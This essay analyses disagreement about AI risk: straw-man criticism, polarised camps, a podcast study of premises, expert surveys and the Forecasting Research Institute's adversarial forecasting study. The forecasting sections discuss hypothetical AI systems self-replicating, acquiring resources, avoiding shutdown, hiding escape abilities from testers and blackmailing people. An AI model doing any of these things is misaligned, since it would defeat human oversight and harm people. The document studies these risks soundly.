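A strict standpoint rule could protect speakers too well. If critics may attack only what someone is willing to endorse, a politician can avoid answering for any awkward consequence of a policy by saying "I never said that". Marcin Lewiński (2011) raised this worry in *Towards a Critique-Friendly Approach to the Straw Man Fallacy Evaluation* and argued that critics' freedom to reformulate a view should depend on the setting, particularly on how precise its rules of interpretation are and how cooperative people expect one another to be. In an online political argument, where the rules are loose and people expect hostility, what looks like a straw man may be harsh but reasonable criticism.

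He is right that settings differ. A blogger may state Amodei's view more harshly than a news reporter may, because blog readers expect an opponent's interpretation, while news readers expect to learn what Amodei said. But even in the strictest setting, the standpoint rule allows critics to pursue a view's implications. Walton lists drawing an unacceptable conclusion from an opponent's own commitments as one of the main ways to argue. John Locke described it in 1690 as pressing someone "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions".

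The critic has to present the implication as an implication. "Amodei wants to abolish democracy" would be a false report, but "Amodei's plans are incompatible with democracy, for the following reason" is an argument, which he can answer by rejecting the reason. Lovely makes an argument of this kind. He quotes Amodei's praise of democratic governance, then argues that it is incompatible with building machines to replace people, because nobody voted for that and nobody would. Readers can see which premises come from Amodei and which from Lovely. Amodei might reply that people would vote for the cures, or that replacing people isn't his aim.

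Mowshowitz goes further, while accepting that Amodei means what he says. He argues that every plan he knows of for building superintelligence ends in a handover, fails, or leads to something worse. If he is right, Amodei is working towards an outcome he sincerely rejects. This would be a more damaging criticism than the one in the headline, and Amodei could not answer it by denying that he wants that outcome, because it rests on a forecast about whether people could keep control of superintelligence. Someone who thinks people could keep control need not accept the conclusion.

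Williams's argument in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) is harder to judge. Williams says it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover, both from his own writing and from the more explicit statements of other leaders at Anthropic. Relying on his writing is legitimate if the inference holds, but relying on his colleagues' statements is riskier. Pragma-dialecticians count as a straw man the remark that a communist's words count for nothing because he is a communist. Williams has a better case than that, since a chief executive chooses his colleagues and is responsible for what they do. But their statements are better evidence of what Anthropic might do than of what Amodei believes, and a critic who is worried about what Anthropic might do doesn't need to prove what Amodei believes.

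### How audiences react, and how camps encourage caricature

In *The Persuasiveness of the Straw Man Rhetorical Technique*, Bizer, Kozak and Holterman (2009) had people read exchanges in which the second speaker either did or didn't distort the first speaker's position. The distortion persuaded readers who had little motivation to pay attention, but not those who had more. Reading a short exchange in a laboratory isn't much like following a public controversy for years. If the result carries over, though, straw men about AI should be most persuasive to people who skim the headlines and least persuasive to those who care enough to object.

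Skimming is easier when people are divided into camps. Bristow and colleagues draw on research into ideological sorting, in which people's opinions on separate questions line up until everyone belongs to one of two groups. Sorting makes it easier to stereotype people and leaves fewer whose views cut across the groups. Bristow and colleagues didn't measure how far this has happened among AI researchers, but they describe the stereotypes they find in the debate. According to these, members of the "ethics" camp think that AI's problems are social and its recent progress mostly hype, while members of the "alignment" camp care about little except extinction, which they regard as a technical problem.

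The names of the camps add to the caricature. "Long-term" implies that the people it describes are farsighted, and makes "short-term" sound like a failing. Using "safety" only for the work of people who worry about extinction implies that an arrest caused by a biased program is not a safety problem.

Sorting probably also makes people less likely to check what others believe. When opinions tend to go together, a listener who hears one can usually guess the rest correctly. The listener then starts to treat these guesses as knowledge, but they are wrong about the people who would have been most useful to hear from. Bristow and colleagues mention the value of "surprising validators", people whose support for a view is unexpected and who help each group to understand the other. Steven Byrnes, who puts the chance of extinction above 10% but opposed a ban on large training runs, could be one.

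## What opposing speakers disagree about

A listener can learn where two sides disagree by collecting their statements and comparing them premise by premise. In *Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong did this with guests of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, where interviews often last two or three hours. They conclude that disagreements about AI risk are "not primarily moral conflicts".

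### How the podcast study works

The study sorts premises into five types: definitional, factual (about the present or past), forecast, causal and evaluative. A premise may be explicit or left unstated (implicit). Language models did nearly all the reading, in six steps:

1. Summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation.
2. Extract from the summary each conclusion and the chain of premises behind it.
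3. Label each conclusion by topic, and as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
4. Pair every optimistic chain with every pessimistic chain on the same topic, and discard the pair if one person could hold both conclusions.
5. In the remaining pairs, find the divergences (incompatible claims about the same thing) and label each by type.
6. Decide which divergences are roots.

Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision.

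A root divergence is one that doesn't depend on any other. To identify the roots, the models had to imagine that the speakers had settled one divergence and ask whether another would then disappear. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence, gave separate interviews, and the models found seven divergences between them. Three are roots:

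- Forecast: will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Causal: if some AI systems go rogue, can good ones stop them before the damage is permanent?
- Factual: does the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technology apply to a disaster that allows no second chance?

The other four disagreements depend on the first root. One is whether developers can build obedience into a machine. LeCun thinks they can, while Yampolskiy thinks no test could prove that they had succeeded, especially if the machine can rewrite itself. Koçak and colleagues say the two men agree about values, since both treat human extinction as unacceptable.

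Two doctoral students checked the models' work by extracting chains by hand from thirty of the summaries and then judging the models' versions. In the November 2025 output, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains, and they had found arguments that the models missed. In the June 2026 output, both students fully accepted 196 of 200 chains and found nothing invented.

This is good evidence that the second step now works. But the students compared the chains with the models' summaries, so they would have missed any remark about fairness that a summary left out. They also did not check the last two steps, which produce the study's main percentages. The same thirty summaries yielded 109 chains in one output and 200 in the next, so any count of premises depends on how finely the models divide an argument.

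### What the guests disagreed about

The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. Koçak and colleagues compared pairs of optimists and pessimists on three topics. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on AI companionship (the effect of AI on human relationships). In most of the companionship pairs, both speakers could therefore be right. For instance, a chatbot may comfort a lonely widower even if he would be better off with a friend.

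The next table shows each premise type's average share of the root divergences. The baseline, in brackets, is that type's share of all premises in the paired chains. If every premise were equally likely to be disputed, the two figures would be about the same.

| Type of divergence | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
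| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

The 33.4% is a share of all divergences on companionship, including those that are not roots. Most of the divergences missing from each column are definitional.

On existential risk, all four differences from the baseline are larger than chance would easily explain. Guests mentioned many facts but rarely disputed them. They disputed forecasts more than twice as often as expected from the baseline, and they disputed values about a third less often than expected.

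After controlling for topic, the researchers found that optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of premises, which counts against the idea that one side argues from evidence and the other from feeling. The most common pessimistic argument was that a superintelligence might pursue goals that leave no place for people. Optimists most often replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, or that engineers design AI, so it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals.

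The dispute about jobs is largely over whether new jobs will replace the old ones, as they did after earlier inventions. Optimists expect that they will, whereas some pessimists think they won't once machines can do the thinking as well. Individual speakers may also disagree about values. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether the labour market will recover without help, which are causal questions. They also disagree about whether a change that is good on average is acceptable if it harms many people.

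Values and definitions were more prominent in the dispute about companionship. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the chatbot company Replika, pointed to measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't contest the measurements, but he thought contact with real people was preferable. But the sample contains only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions on this topic. Evaluative divergences were 7.8 percentage points above their baseline (95% confidence interval from 4.8 below to 20.6 above), and definitional divergences were 3.7 points above theirs. Both intervals include zero, so the contrast with the other two topics is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it.

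### Whether the dispute about extinction is free of values

The example of LeCun and Yampolskiy is less convincing than it looks. Neither man's chain contains an evaluative premise, explicit or implicit, so the models had no values to compare. The researchers themselves added the statement that both men find extinction unacceptable. It is surely true, but it leaves out the value that matters most here, which is how much safety is enough. LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy concludes that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee. One person could believe both, just as passengers board aeroplanes without a guarantee that they won't crash. The two conclusions contradict each other only if superintelligence needs a guarantee that aeroplanes don't, and whether it does is partly a judgement about acceptable risk.

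Guests often leave such judgements unstated. The models classed 42.5% of evaluative premises as implicit, against about 5% of forecasts. Koçak and colleagues anticipate the objection that speakers' unstated values might conflict, and reply that their method recovers implicit premises by assuming each speaker's argument is coherent. But many different values can make an argument coherent, and a model will probably supply a conventional one, such as "human extinction is bad". If it does this for both speakers, they will seem to agree. Using several models doesn't help much if they all supply the same conventional values.

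The method also looks for claims that contradict each other, so it can miss differences of degree. Ada and Ben could both say that extinction would be terrible while Ada's L is a thousand times Ben's, and the models would find no divergence. Hardly anyone on a podcast gives a number for how bad extinction would be, and even fewer give a coefficient of risk aversion.

The study has no separate type for prescriptive claims and counts judgements about both actions and outcomes as evaluative. For example, one of the evaluative roots between Altman and Dalio is whether job losses call for urgent government action, which is a prescriptive question. Two people who agree about how bad an outcome would be but disagree about whether to ban something would therefore look, in the totals, like people with different values. If "nobody should build it" is a guest's conclusion rather than a premise, it isn't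 counted at all. The evaluative type also includes the investor Marc Andreessen's premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, which is a standard of evidence rather than a moral value. On its own, including such premises would make the 11.1% an overestimate of moral disagreement.

People usually cite facts that they expect the listener to accept, so we would expect guests to dispute facts less often than they mention them. Because the shares add up to 100%, a shortage of factual disputes automatically raises the shares of the other types. Leaving facts out of the comparison gives a rough correction. Causal claims then make up about 47% of the remaining premises and 50% of the remaining root divergences, so guests hardly dispute them more than expected. Forecasts rise from 17% of premises to 32% of root divergences, and evaluative claims fall from 27% to 14%. The correction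 therefore still supports the finding that guests seldom dispute values, but it mostly removes the finding about causes.

A dispute can persist even when only a small share of its root divergences are about values. The 11.1% is an average across pairs, so at least one pair in nine has an evaluative root. If two people have three root divergences and only one is about values, their dispute counts as one-third evaluative in the study. They could settle the other two divergences and still disagree about what to do, as Stevenson would have expected.

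Finally, these results all come from one podcast, in which the same host interviewed every guest. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the conversations tend to concentrate on scientific and technological arguments. An interviewer who asked a trade union leader, a bishop and a civil rights lawyer about AI would probably hear more about values. The thousands of pairs also reuse the same 193 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on existential risk. The researchers' margins of error account for this reuse, but not for the possibility that one guest supplied several conclusions.

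I would not dismiss the result, partly because the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration also traced the dispute mainly to forecasts.

It supports the fairly narrow claim that when technically minded people argue about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, they mostly contradict each other about what will happen and why.

### What surveys ask about likelihood and desirability

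Researchers can use surveys to ask everyone the same question, including people who wouldn't be invited onto a podcast. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and received 111 replies. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% (about ten people) were AI safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme.

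Respondents to Field's survey rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. People in the first cluster also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

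The clusters therefore combine forecasts with preferences, and a correlation can't show which came first. Doubting the off switch may lead people to want to wait, or disliking the idea of AGI may make them more likely to believe that the off switch will fail.

The answers also show that it is risky to infer one view from another. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. They presumably think the danger is smaller than others say but still worth some attention.

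Field found that the least concerned people were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Field suggests that better explanations of such concepts would help. They might, but people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature, and people can reasonably reject a theory without knowing its terms. The comparison between professions is also shaky because the sample included only about ten safety researchers.

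In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and the American public mostly the same questions about AI's future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. According to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 adults from an online panel and 1,334 employees took part. The question about discoveries covered only what would be technically possible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

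The two groups agreed on a link between automation and unemployment that podcast guests dispute. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the correlation was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues take this to mean that the groups disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how automation affects employment. That is reasonable, although a gloomy person might give high answers to both questions without thinking the two are connected. Anthropic's staff are also not a random sample of people who know about AI. People who expect rapid progress have more reason to join the company, and staff profit if investors share their expectations.

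These figures don't measure how respondents feel about the future they expect. In an earlier survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) asked about hopes and fears. Of the respondents, 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes, and 64% feared that people would lose their jobs to AI. A hope shows what someone wants, whether or not they think it likely. A fear is harder to interpret, because people usually fear things they think are both bad and reasonably likely.

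| Question | Survey | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Will future AIs be tools without goals of their own? | Field | Likelihood |
| Can we always turn off AIs that behave badly? | Field | Likelihood |
| Is AGI too far away to be worth worrying about? | Field | Both |
| When should we build AGI? | Field | Desirability |
| When could AI make a Nobel-level discovery? | Sacher and colleagues | Likelihood |
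| How much of your work could AI do by 2030? | Sacher and colleagues | Likelihood |
| What are your main hopes for AI? | Anthropic | Desirability |
| What do you fear about AI? | Anthropic | Both |

The large gap between 91% and 39% is a difference in forecasts, so we can't conclude from it whether Anthropic's staff and the public want the same things.

### Whose harms count, and who holds power

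A defender of the AI ethics camp could object that the podcast study compared the wrong opponents. LeCun argues that companies have good reasons to make AI submissive to humans, and Yampolskiy denies that anyone can guarantee it. Neither chain covers which humans would have control. If LeCun is right, a warehouse owner may use a perfectly obedient system to time each worker's toilet breaks, and the workers would gain nothing from AI being under human control. On this view, the important dispute is over whether the people who build and own AI should control it. Optimists and pessimists both assume they should, so comparing the two groups can't reveal that dispute. Casselton's residents raised a similar objection to the oil trains.

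The two camps may also disagree about whose harms matter most. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who believes that being replaced by smarter machines is "a more serious threat to humanity" than bias and discrimination, though he wants people to confront those urgently too. A harm to a minority will nearly always come second when judged by its effect on humanity as a whole. But someone can hold that a society owes more to people it is wronging now than to everyone who might die in a disaster, much as a city that has poisoned one district's water should replace the pipes before it improves its flood defences. That person could fully accept Hinton's forecast and still disagree with him about which problem matters more.

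The study's method is poorly suited to finding this kind of disagreement. In the fourth step, the models discard pairs that differ only in emphasis, and Häggström thinks AI ethics and AI safety differ mostly in emphasis. A guest who calls extinction a distraction from discrimination would probably be counted as an optimist about existential risk, alongside investors who want no regulation. In one pair the models kept, the economist Paul Krugman argued that automation is no worse a threat than past changes in the labour market, while the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that talk of AGI distracts from immediate problems such as lost jobs. Because Ng's argument was about which problems deserve attention, the models found no premise on which the two disagreed, and the pair added nothing to the totals.

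This is a strong case that values and power matter to the wider controversy, but forecasts matter too. Häggström, whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, points out that Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". That is an empirical claim, and Häggström says that if it is true, there is a strong case for spending the money on something else, and if it is false, efforts to silence the warnings are misguided. He complains that AI ethicists rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for existential risk.

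Häggström expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but found that such calls come overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He is inclined to explain this asymmetry psychologically, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Someone who thinks the split is about power could say that people who already have the attention of ministers and company directors don't need to ask anyone else to be quiet.

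One could ask AI ethicists what they would recommend if they put the chance of extinction at 20%, and AI safety researchers what they would recommend at 0.1%. The answers could help show whether the two groups disagree mainly about the forecast or about priorities. Ethicists who would support a pause at 20% disagree mainly about the forecast. Others might say that a 20% chance is one more reason to take decisions away from the companies, and that they would still first compensate the people AI has already harmed. More evidence about superintelligence would do little to change these ethicists' priorities.

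## The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events, ran an adversarial collaboration on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together and agree on a method for studying their dispute and, ideally, on what evidence should change each side's mind. The forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* credits the term to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

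### From the 2022 tournament to the 2023 study

The project followed a tournament that the Institute held from June to October 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Some were experts in these subjects and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the tournament to reward both accuracy and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

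The explanations did little to narrow the two groups' disagreement about AI. The median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the arguments for worrying, while others suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested these suspicions with 22 people. The eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the team expected them to put it above 10%. Most were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, or by others in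 the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. The team also looked for people who explained themselves well and cooperated with others.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls every two weeks, usually with a moderator. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and questioned specialists from organisations including DeepMind.

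Everyone forecast the same event, an "existential catastrophe", defined as human extinction or a collapse beyond recovery. Collapse meant that, for at least a million years, either the population stays below one million or the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of the funder's researchers thought the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developed after 2022. The panel could not meet after an extinction, but the rule still defines what participants were forecasting.

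| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and three of the six said that governments or the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. That reason had nothing to do with the sceptics' arguments. Another went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but doesn't kill everyone straight away. That person may have been no less afraid of AI than before, because a takeover with survivors falls outside the definition. The study also had no comparison group of similar people who made forecasts without talking to their opponents, so nobody can say how much of this small movement the discussions caused.

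A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The 2024 report considers four explanations for the gap: poor engagement, different expectations about the next few years, different expectations about the longer term, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

### Whether the two groups understood each other

In a closing survey, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. Both groups listed the sceptics' arguments that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for worry is mostly theoretical. They also both listed the concerned group's arguments that progress is fast, that nobody knows how to give AI the right aims, and that competition makes developers careless. The sceptics could not have summarised the case for concern this well if they had never heard it.

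The evidence against poor engagement has limits, because the researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched, and a person can list an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Some participants complained that the other group misunderstood them, and three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence "moderate" in one chapter and "strong" in the conclusion, and "moderate" seems right.

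### Value of information

If the groups disagree because they expect different things from the next few years, events before 2030 should bring their views closer. To test this, participants and staff collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the main question. Participants then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four in-depth questions. For each event, they gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't, as implied by each person's answers.

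They scored each crux by its value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. The score uses a standard measure of the distance between a new forecast a and an old forecast b:

D(a, b) = a × log(a / b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a) / (1 − b))

The distance is zero if the forecast stays the same. It gives changes at very low probabilities more weight than simple subtraction would, which matters when half the participants start near 0.1%. Let u be someone's present forecast of catastrophe and k the probability they give to the crux event. Let u₁ be their forecast if the event happens and u₀ their forecast if it doesn't. Then:

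Value of information = k × D(u₁, u) + (1 − k) × D(u₀, u)

In an example from the report, a concerned person puts catastrophe at 25%. There is a 20% chance of an event that would lower this to 6.2%, and otherwise it will rise to 29.7%. The two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, average 25%. They have to, because someone who expected to become less worried on average should be less worried already. With logarithms to base 10, the distance is 0.0536 for the fall and 0.0025 for the rise:

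0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127

An oracle that revealed whether AI will cause the catastrophe would be worth 0.244 to this person on the same scale. The crux is worth about 5% of that. It could cut the forecast by three-quarters, but it usually resolves the other way, which hardly changes the forecast.

The example is typical of the best questions in the study. Among the questions most informative to each participant, the median was 5.3% as informative as an oracle in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. The sceptics' figure is a larger share of a much smaller total, because they were already nearly certain and had little left to learn.

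### Value of discrimination

A question can inform two people without bringing them closer. The second score, value of discrimination, measures how much less two people expect to disagree once they know the answer. Their disagreement is the distance between their forecasts, counted in both directions:

J(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

Let a and b now be the two people's present forecasts, with the same subscripts as before. Then:

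Value of discrimination = J(a, b) − [k × J(a₁, b₁) + (1 − k) × J(a₀, b₀)]

The two people usually disagree about k as well, so the researchers use the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. A positive score means the pair should end up closer together, and a negative score means they should end up further apart.

The best crux by this measure was about METR, an organisation then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Will METR or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory? The researchers compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all, and this question did more than any other to narrow the gap for 49 of them. The median pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, gave these forecasts of existential catastrophe:

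| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that testers would find the abilities and Yael thought 31.5%, which gives a compromise of about 22%. Their disagreement on the logarithmic scale is 0.493 now and should average 0.466 once the answer is known, a reduction of 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the gap of 22.7 points and get 21.48, while averaging the last two gaps in the table gives 21.66. By either method, the best question that 22 people could find in eight weeks would narrow the gap by about one point on average.

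Blake's view hardly changes whatever happens. The gap narrows mainly because Yael would worry less if several more years passed without the dangerous abilities appearing. If they did appear, the gap would widen. So even the best crux would not move both of them toward a shared middle position.

### What would change minds by 2030

This table gives the median answers to some of the questions. The medians in a row can come from different people, so the last two columns don't have to average out to a group's overall forecast.

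| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk if it does / doesn't | Sceptics' risk if it does / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find the three abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their forecasts of catastrophe | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
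| Major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| The American economy averages 4% growth | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Neither economic growth, a common topic in arguments about AI, nor a law requiring companies to test models before release would change the median person's view of AI risk in either group.

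Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants probably meant that if people whose reasoning they trust became more or less worried, they would infer that something important had happened, not that they would simply copy them. The question about safety researchers was the most likely to widen the disagreement between the groups. Those researchers will probably stay worried, which would make concerned participants more worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question would not have changed their forecasts at all.

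Participants also disagreed about what the same event would mean. "Gus", a sceptic, would have raised a forecast from 0.5% to 5% if testers found the three abilities. "Ume", a concerned participant, would have cut a forecast from 60% to 3%, because only a system with good intentions, or an oddly stupid one, would let testers see that it could escape. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less danger, and four saw no connection. "Vincent", who was in the concerned group, took explosive growth as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. "Stella", who was in the same group, pointed out that the question excluded output from AI outside human control, so a yes would mean that people had managed to control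 very powerful systems. Knowing whether the growth had happened wouldn't settle their dispute, which is about causes.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the short-term questions they examined don't explain most of the disagreement. That is probably right, but 5% is the effect of a single question, and they didn't ask how people would react to several surprises at once. Most of the sceptics also couldn't have expected their forecasts to move much, however good the questions were, because someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, give more than a 10% chance to news that would raise it to 1%.

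People also may not react as they predict. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of how governments or the public had reacted to AI. One question asked about AI causing two increasingly destructive disasters. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour.

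### Longer periods and wider outcomes

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned group). They also gave similar chances that AI or its misuse would eventually cause a very bad outcome, defined as extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

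| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Much of the gap therefore comes from asking about one extreme outcome with a deadline. The concerned group put nearly all of its 40% before 2100. The sceptics gave 7.6% to the years before 2100, 12% to the following century and 20% to the eight centuries after that. These total nearly 40% rather than 30% because medians of separate answers needn't add up. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450, although three sceptics said never.

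The sceptics expected the delay because they thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, against 4% in the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that an AI wouldn't need robots because it could pay or blackmail people to act for it.

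The groups agree less than the bottom row suggests, because they had different disasters in mind. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics thought it more likely than the concerned group did, at 4% against 2%, that people would use AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state. Two people may both say 30%, but if one is worried about a surveillance state and the other about runaway AI, they will want different precautions.

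### Different standards of evidence

The fourth explanation is that the groups reason differently about everything, not only AI. One participant, "Teshi", observed that sceptics list the steps that must all happen for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the steps that must all happen for it to survive. If there are five steps and each has an even chance, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which has lasted hundreds of thousands of years will be gone by 2100, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that people will go on thriving beside something much cleverer than themselves.

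The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations. Their opponents thought past rates of change were a poor guide to an unprecedented technology.

This explanation fits the evidence well, but it is the least tested of the four. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed the pattern in what participants wrote, but they said a detailed analysis was beyond the scope of the project. They didn't test whether the same people would divide in the same way when reasoning about an unrelated subject, such as climate change.

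### Sample size and recruitment

Each group had eleven people, so recruiting one or two different people could have changed the ranking of the cruxes. The researchers checked this by drawing thousands of simulated groups from the real participants.

Among the concerned, the questions about explosive growth and about safety researchers ranked near the top in almost every draw. Among the sceptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above any given other question in about three-quarters of the draws, and the order of most of the others was largely noise.

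Recruitment limits the conclusions more than sample size does. The concerned participants came largely through one funder and one movement, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, so the groups differed in profession and social circle as well as in their views on AI. The study can't show which of these differences produced the gap. The researchers also did not set out to recruit critics of AI's present harms or people who welcome AI successors, so the study left out many people who argue about AI in public. Views also varied within each group. The most worried sceptic ended at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%, far closer to each other than to many in their own groups.

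### How the forecasts have scored so far

Nobody can yet score the tournament's forecasts for 2100, but some of its shorter-term forecasts can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. One measure was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

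Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, so the experts' better forecasts of AI progress may not mean they are more likely to be right about extinction. The experts had also expected faster progress in climate technology, and there they were further from the truth. For example, green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Perhaps the experts expect most technologies to advance quickly, and AI happened to be one that did. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between a person's accuracy on the short-term questions and their forecasts of long-term risk. These scores also provide little direct evidence about the concerned group of 2023, whom the researchers recruited separately.

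Most of the 2023 cruxes resolve in 2030, though they can resolve "yes" sooner. The mathematics crux was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem by then, as judged by a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers. The sceptics put the probability at 20% and the concerned group put it at 10%, but neither group expected a yes to change their forecasts of catastrophe much.

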